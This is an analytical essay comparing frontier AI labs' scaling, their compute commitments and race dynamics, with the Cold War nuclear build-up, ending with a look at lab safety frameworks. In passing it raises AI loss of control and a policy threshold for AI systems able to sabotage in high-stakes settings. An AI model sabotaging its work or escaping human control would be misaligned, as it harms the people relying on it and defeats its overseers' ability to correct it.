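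In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. If it had stopped that research and kept its customers, it would have saved an amount equal to about 60% of its revenue, which would have tempted a company that cared only about this year's profit. Anthropic must expect later models to earn far more, or expect to lose customers without them, but we can't tell which from its accounts.

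Investors are paying for future models too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, so a $1 trillion valuation is nearly 15 times its annual sales. That is hard to justify unless sales keep growing quickly. When the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown in September, AI stocks fell.

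Labs also give non-financial reasons for scaling. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists benefits that people expect from AGI, including cures for diseases and treatments for ageing, and cites an essay by Amodei. If those benefits are real, a year's delay would mean that people die who could have been saved, whether or not a rival exists. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic could slow down and still serve this purpose, but it could not halt development permanently.

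A lab pursuing gain would have less reason to hurry if it had no rivals, because its customers would have nowhere else to go and a new model would partly replace sales of the old one. Gain is therefore a better explanation of why labs scale at all than of why they scale so fast.

### Computing power bought years ahead

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It will incur around $448 billion of this before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has no public filing, but AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts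 its signed computing contracts at about $730 billion. That figure counts the contracts at face value and includes sums that are only upper limits.

Much of this spending is hard to get out of. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, seen by Reuters, listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending with six partners over a decade. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay it however little it uses. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic warned investors that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized", and said it had to expand revenue rapidly to meet them.

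A company could sign long contracts like these to save money, even if it feared no one. Computing power costs significantly more on short-term contracts, and Anthropic blamed such contracts for most of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. A fast-growing company in any industry would want long contracts for the same reason.

Once a lab has signed a contract for more computing, though, slowing down costs it much more. Suppose a lab with no rivals earns $12 billion a year and spends $10 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, for a profit of $1 billion. It expects a better model to double its revenue, so it signs a contract to raise its computing spending to $20 billion a year. With the better model, it would earn $24 billion and make a profit of $3 billion. Without it, the lab would still earn $12 billion but would lose $9 billion a year. Signing the contract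 therefore raises the cost of holding back from $2 billion a year in lost profit to $12 billion, even though the lab still has no rivals.

Anthropic's actual figures support this. If its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, it would take in $289 billion. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The total, about $436 billion, is less than the $448 billion in commitments, even before salaries. Anthropic therefore needs to grow. Some of that growth might come from its current models, since many businesses are still learning to use them.

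A short pause would be affordable, however. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, and its cash and credit would cover about two years at that rate even with no revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised. The commitments are a much stronger reason against a pause of several years than against one of six months.

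Labs have committed to pay for computers, which they could use to serve more customers or do safety research instead of training a more capable model. A lab could also try to renegotiate, since a supplier would rather take less money than see its largest customer go bankrupt. But if a lab has to pay for the chips anyway, using them to train the next model costs it little extra.

The labs' suppliers depend on this spending too. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion of Oracle contracts, all from OpenAI, and Dina reports that Broadcom has sought $60 billion in debt to fund chips for Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, so a slowdown at the labs would probably affect the whole economy. These companies, like Cold War weapons bureaucracies and contractors, have their own reasons to want the build-up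 to continue.

Staff also add to the momentum, although their effect is harder to measure. A researcher who joined a lab to build the most capable model in the world may not want to spend two years doing something else, and competitors pay top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that pauses alone risks losing the people it would need to resume scaling.

### Arguments that AI is not an arms race

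If labs scale mainly for gain, the term "arms race" may be misleading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count someone as racing only if their main aim is to reach AGI before others do. They say a race needs a finish line, which is why "there is no GDP race". By this definition, a lab that trains larger models to increase its sales isn't racing, even if it spends as much as a lab that is racing.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a different argument in Time in 2023. One side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so a side can lose by hurrying. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, and expects to sprint more carefully than he would.

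Grace also separates what is good for society from what is good for the people racing. Most of us may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune" might. This weakens her conclusion as a prediction about labs, because rushing can be bad for everyone collectively and still benefit those who expect to get rich while sharing the risk of disaster with everyone else.

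A later forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, turns Grace's point into a model of two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth *W*, and losing to the other side's AI is worth −*W*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever wins has a chance *q* of losing control of the AI, a disaster worth −*D* to each side. If neither builds, both get 0.

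The table gives one side's average payoffs when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, so disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither side builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds alone** | 5 | −10 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Only the other side builds** | −14 | −26 |

When *q* is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *q* is 20%, building alone has an expected payoff of −10, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint, so this is an assurance game. The game changes from the first type to the second when *q* equals *W* / (*W* + *D*), which is 10% here.

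The essay replied to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had written that no agreement could hold unless the chance of disaster was well above 50%, because a side that held back would be helpless if the other built in secret. But the formula for the switch doesn't include how bad it is to lose. The essay adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be possible.

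That is correct, but how bad losing would be still affects how much trust an agreement needs, as it did in Jervis's assurance game. At a 20% chance of disaster, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 44% likely to do the same. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, that threshold rises to about 62%. Fear of losing can therefore make the agreement fail, even though it can't turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

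One commenter suggested that winning might be worth more to decision-makers than the essay assumed, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. The author doubted that governments think this way but agreed that lab chiefs might. The commenter also thought that losing might not be so bad if the winner shared most of the loser's values. In that case, both sides can prefer a race to mutual restraint, which game theory calls deadlock. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth −2 and the chance of disaster is 2%, a race is worth about 2.1 to each side, compared with 0 for mutual restraint.

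Deadlock is the purest form of the gain explanation, because neither side would want a pause even if it trusted the other completely. It seems more plausible for companies than for states, because a company's staff and investors could become extremely rich if it comes first, and it may still have a good business if it comes second.

Momentum fits into the same model. The essay assumes that holding back costs nothing, but a lab that has signed contracts must pay for them even if it holds back. If holding back costs 5, the chance of disaster at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game rises from 10% to 15%. A lab that puts the chance at 12%, and knows that its rival will hold back, would therefore hold back before signing its contracts but build after signing them.

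Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. They lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its risks, including war and loss of control. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. Racing then no longer beats restraint when the other side holds back, since both are worth 3.

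With these numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better (1 against 0) if the other side races. So a side will race if it has even the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, but racing is never worse under that ranking either. They need to add something, such as the extra benefits they expect from cooperation, to make restraint strictly better.

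They don't say what a side should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. Holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing may convince the rival that it has no choice. This reply works well if the rival is scaling out of fear, but much less well if it is scaling for gain, since a rival that wants to increase its sales would carry on after the other side had stopped, and might pick up its customers.

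### Karpf on concern and self-interest

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It is also asking them to fund further development of that technology. In September 2026, Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's call for a slowdown. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

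Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. For instance, Amodei wants every frontier lab to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has already agreed to. Karpf replies that banks put up with resident supervisors only because the government forces them to. He adds that if evaluators earned a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. In effect, he argues that a lab can't bring its moral concern into line with its self-interest on its own, so the law has to do it.

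Karpf's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. A sincere person who believed that Anthropic was the safest lab would also propose rules that Anthropic already followed, and would want it to raise money. Delaying a share sale doesn't prove concern about safety either, since Altman, whom Karpf trusts less than Amodei, said in the same week that safety worries would delay OpenAI's own share sale. But Karpf's argument can hold even if Amodei is sincere, if good intentions give way whenever acting on them costs a lot of money, as it does with the commitments and share prices of 2026.

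### Telling fear from gain

Much of what a lab fears is losing money. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, from about 144% in the second, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to how its models compared with those of OpenAI and others. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't "close the loop", meaning have AI improve itself. A company that believes this has a reason to scale that combines fear with the pursuit of gain.

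Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $14 billion from the next one, which costs $6 billion a year to develop. With no rival, the new model would bring in only $4 billion more, so the lab wouldn't build it. Now suppose a rival is about to take half the lab's customers, which would cut its earnings to $5 billion unless it builds the new model. The new model is then worth $9 billion a year, of which $4 billion is gain and $5 billion is avoided loss. The lab would therefore build it, but would stop if its rival stopped.

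If the new model cost only $3 billion a year, the lab would build it with or without a rival. It would also build it without a rival at the original $6 billion if it had already promised to pay $4 billion of that for computing, because canceling would save only $2 billion.

Large financial commitments also make the fear of falling behind more reasonable. OpenAI could survive being far behind Google in its early years partly because it owed very little. A lab that needs rapid growth to pay its bills may not survive losing half its customers, even if its rival's model is harmless.

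If a lab would stop scaling once it knew that its rivals had stopped, fear of being outpaced was keeping it going. If it would carry on, gain or momentum is enough to explain its scaling. Nobody has tested this, and a lab's refusal to stop unilaterally can't settle the question, because labs driven by fear and labs driven by gain would both refuse. Anthropic's stated willingness to slow down with everyone else is more informative, but Anthropic gives up nothing by making that promise until the others actually slow down.

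A lab's contracts might indicate whether it expects to join a pause, since a lab that did would want the right to suspend its payments during one. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and can drop parts of the Microsoft deal if the capacity never arrives. Neither condition covers an industry-wide pause. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect to join one, since the suppliers may have refused such a clause, or Anthropic may have planned to use the chips for something else during a pause.

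The length of the pause would matter as well. A lab with Anthropic's reserves could pause for three months at little cost and get good publicity. Its motives would be much clearer if its rivals paused for several years and it had to choose between joining them and paying its bills.

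## Whether having enough stopped the nuclear build-up

If fear of a disarming first strike drives a nuclear build-up, a state should stop adding weapons once it is confident that enough would survive. The United States is the best test of this, because in the 1960s its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calculated how much was enough and announced that the country had it.

### Assured destruction

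McNamara's standard was "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society even after a well-planned surprise attack on American forces. He set it out in December 1964 in the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, but he thought any industrial country would find it intolerable to lose a quarter of its people and more than two thirds of its industry.

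The memorandum estimates what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. Each warhead would be about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The last column below shows the extra deaths in each row divided by the extra warheads.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 million | 65% | 210,000 |
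| 400 | 68 million | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 million | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 80% | 23,000 |

Four hundred warheads would kill nearly 30% of the population. Another 400 would add about ten percentage points to that and only three to the industrial damage, because the attacker would run out of large cities. Beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara therefore settled on 400 "equivalent megatons", a unit that adjusts for the different blast effects of large and small bombs.

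McNamara's threshold was a judgement call, and he later lowered it to 20–25% of the population and half of industry. Two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published new estimates in which 200 warheads would kill 21% of the Soviet population and destroy 72% of Soviet industry, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period. So 200 would have met the lower threshold, but McNamara was still using the figure of 400 in 1967.

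The Navy's 232 targets were in the same range, and according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, General Maxwell Taylor thought in 1960 that "a few hundred" missiles would be enough. Leitenberg (2026) points out that such estimates are fairly easy to make because large cities can't move, so the list of targets hardly changes.

The United States had far more than this. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of September 1967, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, so the country could lose four fifths of them and still deliver 400. A year earlier, he had said in a speech that a nation can reach a point where more military hardware no longer brings more security, and that the United States had reached it (McNamara and VanDeMark, *In Retrospect*).

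### Fewer new missiles, more warheads

The United States did stop adding missiles. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara planned for about 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 submarine missiles through 1971. He expected the Soviet ICBM force to grow from about 340 to between 660 and 1,000 over the same period. The Soviet Union exceeded that range and overtook the United States, but the United States still built no more launchers to catch up, which is how a state with a sufficient force should behave.

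The total American stockpile also peaked in 1967, at about 31,000 warheads, but that is weaker evidence. Most of these were short-range and air-defence weapons, which had little to do with assured destruction, and the total fell largely because the military retired these weapons.

Meanwhile the number of strategic warheads, those that could reach the Soviet Union, was about to double. The US State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967) gives about 4,000 for 1967 and projects 8,000 for 1976. The increase came from fitting missiles with several separately aimed warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). McNamara planned to put MIRVs on 400 Minuteman missiles and on the 496 missiles of 31 submarines. With three warheads on each of those Minutemen and about ten on each of the new submarine missiles, the same 1,710 launchers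 could carry roughly 7,000 warheads.

McNamara described MIRVs mainly as insurance in case the Soviet Union both built a large missile defence and put accurate MIRVs on its own heavy missiles, a combination he called unlikely but possible. He thought the planned missiles and bombers together would be "clearly adequate" against even more extreme threats. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson*, his successor, Clifford (1968), likewise called the existing forces "more than adequate" against the expected threat, and then recommended a programme to meet a greater one.

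The United States kept its MIRVs after much of this danger had passed. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited both sides' missile defences to a token level, and it went on installing MIRVs. One could defend this as a precaution in case the treaty collapsed, but State Department analysts had warned in 1967 that Soviet leaders would almost certainly see the extra warheads as a serious threat, and that uncertainty would push both sides towards worst-case assumptions.

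Paul Nitze, a US official who had worked with McNamara, later said that the United States had chosen "to stress technological improvement rather than expanded force levels", according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a Nitze biography. The US did limit its number of missiles, but the competition continued in warheads and accuracy.

The Soviet Union passed McNamara's threshold as well. The State Department estimated that a Soviet second strike in 1967 would have killed 80–100 million Americans, at least two fifths of the population, up from 25–35 million in early 1965. The Soviet stockpile still kept growing until about 1986, when it exceeded 40,000 warheads. The world total peaked the same year at about 70,300 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*).

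### Countries that kept small forces

Britain, France and China kept only small retaliatory forces, an approach known as minimum deterrence that resembles the US Navy's finite deterrence. For British planners this meant being able to destroy Moscow. When the Soviet Union built missile defences around the city, Britain spent about £1 billion on decoys and modified warheads to get through them, without enlarging its submarine fleet. Neither Britain nor France ever had many more than 500 warheads, even when the Soviet Union had tens of thousands.

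Both could also count on American protection, and neither could have afforded a superpower's arsenal. China is a better test because it had no such ally after it fell out with the Soviet Union. In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese-language sources that China's leaders judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. They then stopped building weapons and producing the material for them.

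By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy but still no more than a few hundred warheads, so poverty could explain only some of this restraint.

China has since expanded its arsenal. It had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 now. Since 2020 it has also built some 320 missile silos. The table gives Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for all nine nuclear states. The notes on recent changes also draw on Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*.

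| Country | Usable warheads, early 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Possibly growing |
| United States | 3,700 | Shrinking slowly |
| China | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | Stable, with growth planned |
| Britain | 225 | Stable, but the government raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021 |
| India | 190 | Growing |
| Pakistan | 170 | Stable in 2025, but likely to grow |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
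| North Korea | 60 | Growing |

Zhang thinks that China's standard for having enough stayed the same while its main adversary changed. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and feared that accurate American weapons and missile defences would leave it too little to strike back with. A force that was enough against Moscow would no longer be enough. For illustration, if China had 50 warheads that could reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 80% of them, ten would be left, and the United States has several dozen interceptors to shoot at them.

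Some American officials believe that China wants parity or wants to coerce its neighbours. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, which it has stopped repeating, would still be less than half of today's American stockpile. The new silos and the early-warning system that China is developing fit Zhang's account fairly well.

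But the Pentagon also thinks China is probably developing low-yield weapons for its precise regional missiles, which would be of little use to a state that only wanted to threaten cities in retaliation. Chinese sources have an interest in describing the build-up as defensive. Fear for survival is probably the main reason for the build-up, but it may not be the only one.

### When weapons stop being safe

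An arsenal is enough only as long as its weapons can survive an attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors are undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and hiding them. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the problem dates back to the Cold War, when American intelligence was much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most outsiders realised. If so, Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that they had enough, however many warheads they owned.

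McNamara's memorandum for the 1968 budget shows how much the cost of a secure force could depend on the attack it had to survive. It compares the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload, the weight a missile delivers to its target, on Minuteman and Polaris. Owning that much payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. After a light Soviet attack, each thousand pounds that survived and worked would have cost $6.9 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. After a heavy attack, the cost would have risen to $62 million on Minuteman but stayed at $31.8 million on Polaris.

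McNamara also considered how the balance might look from Moscow. He imagined a Soviet planner making extremely cautious assumptions about a future Soviet force built around heavy missiles with multiple warheads, alongside expensive missile defences. This planner would expect the missiles that survived an American first strike to kill less than 10% of Americans. The State Department's estimate of 80–100 million deaths was for the actual force of 1967, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but cautious assumptions probably explain much of the large gap between them. A planner who accepted the lower figure would have asked for more missiles.

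Vulnerability explains the Soviet and Chinese build-ups better than the American one. In a 1964 memorandum, McNamara wrote that the Soviets were highly unlikely to be able to destroy any significant number of Polaris submarines at sea, even by the early 1970s. The memorandum also includes an estimate that 640 Polaris missiles, 540 Minutemen or 160 B-52 bombers could each meet the assured-destruction standard alone. If the Soviets improved their missile defence and aimed 300 missiles at the silos, the number of Minutemen required rose to 950. The United States had enough Minutemen even for that case, in addition to its submarines and bombers.

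### The pursuit of advantage

The American war plan did not change. It still called for much more than the destruction of cities. It included a long list of targets, many of them military, and the United States kept enough warheads to cover them. William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that people assumed the United States was now planning instead to attack cities with a few hundred megatons.

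The main reason to aim at an enemy's weapons is "damage limitation", which means reducing the number of one's own people who would die if deterrence failed. A leader could want this without wanting to start a war. In 1964 McNamara's staff estimated that a large Soviet attack in the 1970s could kill 163 million of 210 million Americans. Spending $5.2 billion on fallout shelters for everyone would lower this to 120 million. Spending $30 billion on shelters, missile defences and attacks on Soviet weapons would lower it to 41 million, if the Soviets delayed their strike on cities.

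But the Soviets could cancel these gains by building more missiles, which McNamara believed would cost them substantially less than the defences would cost the United States. In the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted that they would do so if the United States built a heavy missile defence. He therefore rejected any attempt to keep American deaths very low regardless of how the Soviets responded.

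Damage limitation also means that no fixed number of warheads is enough, because the number a state needs rises with its rival's arsenal. Suppose a state needs 400 warheads for cities and wants to aim two at each of its rival's 1,000 silos, for a total of 2,400. If the rival builds 500 more silos, the state needs 3,400, even with the same number of cities. Michael Krepon makes this point in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), where he attributes the Cold War competition to "the twin impulses of seeking advantage and fearing disadvantage".

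Two political scientists think that leaders had sound reasons to want an advantage. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority can take more risks in a crisis because it would suffer less in a war. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American leaders never fully trusted the nuclear stalemate to last and competed to exploit its weaknesses. Kroenig's claim is hard to test because nuclear crises are rare and the side with more warheads often had other advantages too. The United States had far more warheads during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but it was also operating close to its own coast. If leaders believed Kroenig's claim, that would explain the build-up even if the claim is false.

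One side's pursuit of advantage also does much to make the other side's weapons vulnerable to attack. McNamara noted that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed Soviet forces. A state that wants only the ability to retaliate can have enough weapons, but it may have to keep building if its rival wants more than that.

### Services, laboratories and contractors

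McNamara based his choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles less on his calculations than his memoranda suggest. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, who wrote that McNamara chose a number Congress would find acceptably large and could not himself show that it was strategically necessary. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Kaufmann called assured destruction a device for fending off such demands. It worked quite well as a budget argument for holding the Air Force to 1,000 missiles, but that did not mean the government had decided it was safe with 400 warheads.

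Several insiders and scholars have blamed the build-up on the people who designed and made the weapons. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), Herbert York drew on his time as a weapons-laboratory director and Pentagon official to argue that technical enthusiasm had repeatedly led the United States to build more than it needed. In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), James Kurth observed that major aerospace contractors tended to get a new contract when an old production line was about to close. The pressure to keep a factory busy resembles the pressure on an AI company that has already paid for its chips.

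The Air Force, for example, wanted 200 new bombers at a cost of $8.9–11.5 billion. McNamara's staff calculated that about 600 bomber weapons, on top of the missiles, would add only 10–15 million Soviet deaths and a percentage point or two of industrial damage. McNamara saw no case for the new bombers under assured destruction, but the project continued after he left office and became the B-1. President Carter cancelled it in 1977, and President Reagan revived it in 1981.

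More recently, the estimated cost of Sentinel, the next American ICBM, has risen about 81% above original projections. Kristensen and Korda note that the government had dismissed apparently viable and potentially far cheaper alternatives. They list corporate lobbying among the usual causes of nuclear modernisation, but think the most important is probably the wish to keep a second-strike force secure as rivals improve their weapons and defences.

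Domestic pressure better explains why weapons were hard to cancel than how many there were. The Air Force and its contractors wanted more missiles throughout the 1970s, but the number of launchers stayed flat. In the 1990s, when most of the reduction in the world's stockpiles took place, the same groups could only slow the cuts. In 1995, according to Brookings, the National Security Council proposed a strategic stockpile of 2,500 warheads, more than six times McNamara's 400, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected it as too low.

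### Races against rivals who were not there

Two episodes come close to showing what happens when a side learns that it isn't behind. The United States and Britain began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. But German officials had decided in 1942 against an industrial-scale effort, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for it had disappeared.

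The war with Japan continued, so fear of Germany was no longer the only motive. The project had also cost a lot of money, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After Sputnik, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1966 it had 934 ICBMs to the Soviets' fewer than 400. McNamara admitted the following year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

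American planners could reasonably say in 1961 that the Soviets might still build missiles quickly, as they eventually did. But by then the Soviets had an American lead to respond to, so the mistaken American belief in a missile gap had helped to create the arms race.

Later American forecasts about China were wrong in the same way. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate of the actual stockpile in 2020 was in the low 200s. Current projections could still be right, since satellites can photograph the new silos and China has already passed 600 warheads. But a state that builds weapons in response to a forecast will sometimes be responding to weapons that its rival never builds.

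### When the ceiling held

A secure second-strike force allowed leaders to stop building more weapons, but they stopped only if they wanted those weapons solely for retaliation. Britain, France and, for several decades, China came close to this position. The United States applied this standard to its missile launchers and budget debates, but its war plans still called for attacks on Soviet forces. There is little sign that the Soviet Union applied it to anything before the mid-1980s.

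The ceilings that held were all based on a list of target cities, which doesn't get longer when a rival builds more missiles. They also depended on leaders' confidence that their weapons would survive an attack and get through defences, and China's ceiling stopped holding when its leaders lost that confidence. The American ceiling also required a defence secretary who was willing to refuse the Air Force, and even he allowed the number of warheads to double.

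The world's total inventory has fallen from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 today, and the great majority of that reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. By then the superpowers had been able to destroy each other's cities many times over for decades, so having enough warheads does not explain the cuts. They came from changes in how much the superpowers feared each other and what they hoped to gain.

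The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In early 2026 President Macron announced that France would expand its arsenal, The Wire China reports. The number of warheads available for use had by then risen nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

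## Whether any lab has reached an adequate safety margin

AI labs probably have less safety margin than a comparison with Robert McNamara's missile buildup suggests, and they use that margin for a different purpose than the comparison assumes. McNamara stopped adding launchers once he was satisfied that the United States had enough missiles. By that standard, labs that keep scaling after reaching an adequate safety margin seem to have passed the same point and ignored it.

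When a lab shows that a model is safe enough, it gets permission, usually from itself, to keep scaling, so meeting the safety standard doesn't give it a reason to stop.

### How a safety framework works

A lab's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the lab tests for, what safeguards the lab needs if a model has them, and who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

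A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's leaders make the final decision.

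In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation, and that summer the company had to apply it to a Critical model for the first time. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The framework caused delays of several weeks, but OpenAI found the margin adequate and released the model on September 3.

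OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, it was still describing the update as future work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly defines capability levels at which a model could pose a significant or severe risk without safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches the most serious levels. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind considers it acceptable for further development and release.

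If a model does reach one, the company has to judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or, if the model can do advanced AI research, before high-risk internal use. The company can continue development without this judgement, but it needs adequate security against theft.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

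| Lab | What the lab has to conclude | How rivals can affect the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| **Google DeepMind** | The remaining risk is acceptable | If similar models have few safeguards, releasing another one adds less risk |
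| **Anthropic** | The benefits justify the remaining risk | Anthropic commits to delays only in situations that depend on its rivals |

None of the three companies says what level of capability would be enough. A larger safety margin therefore gives a lab more room to scale under its framework, but no new reason to stop.

### Standards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism. Before making such a change, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system, and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

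The last condition is an important limit. If two labs both followed the rule, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, so they couldn't lower each other's standards. But a third lab with weak safeguards and no such rule could lead both to weaken theirs almost to its level.

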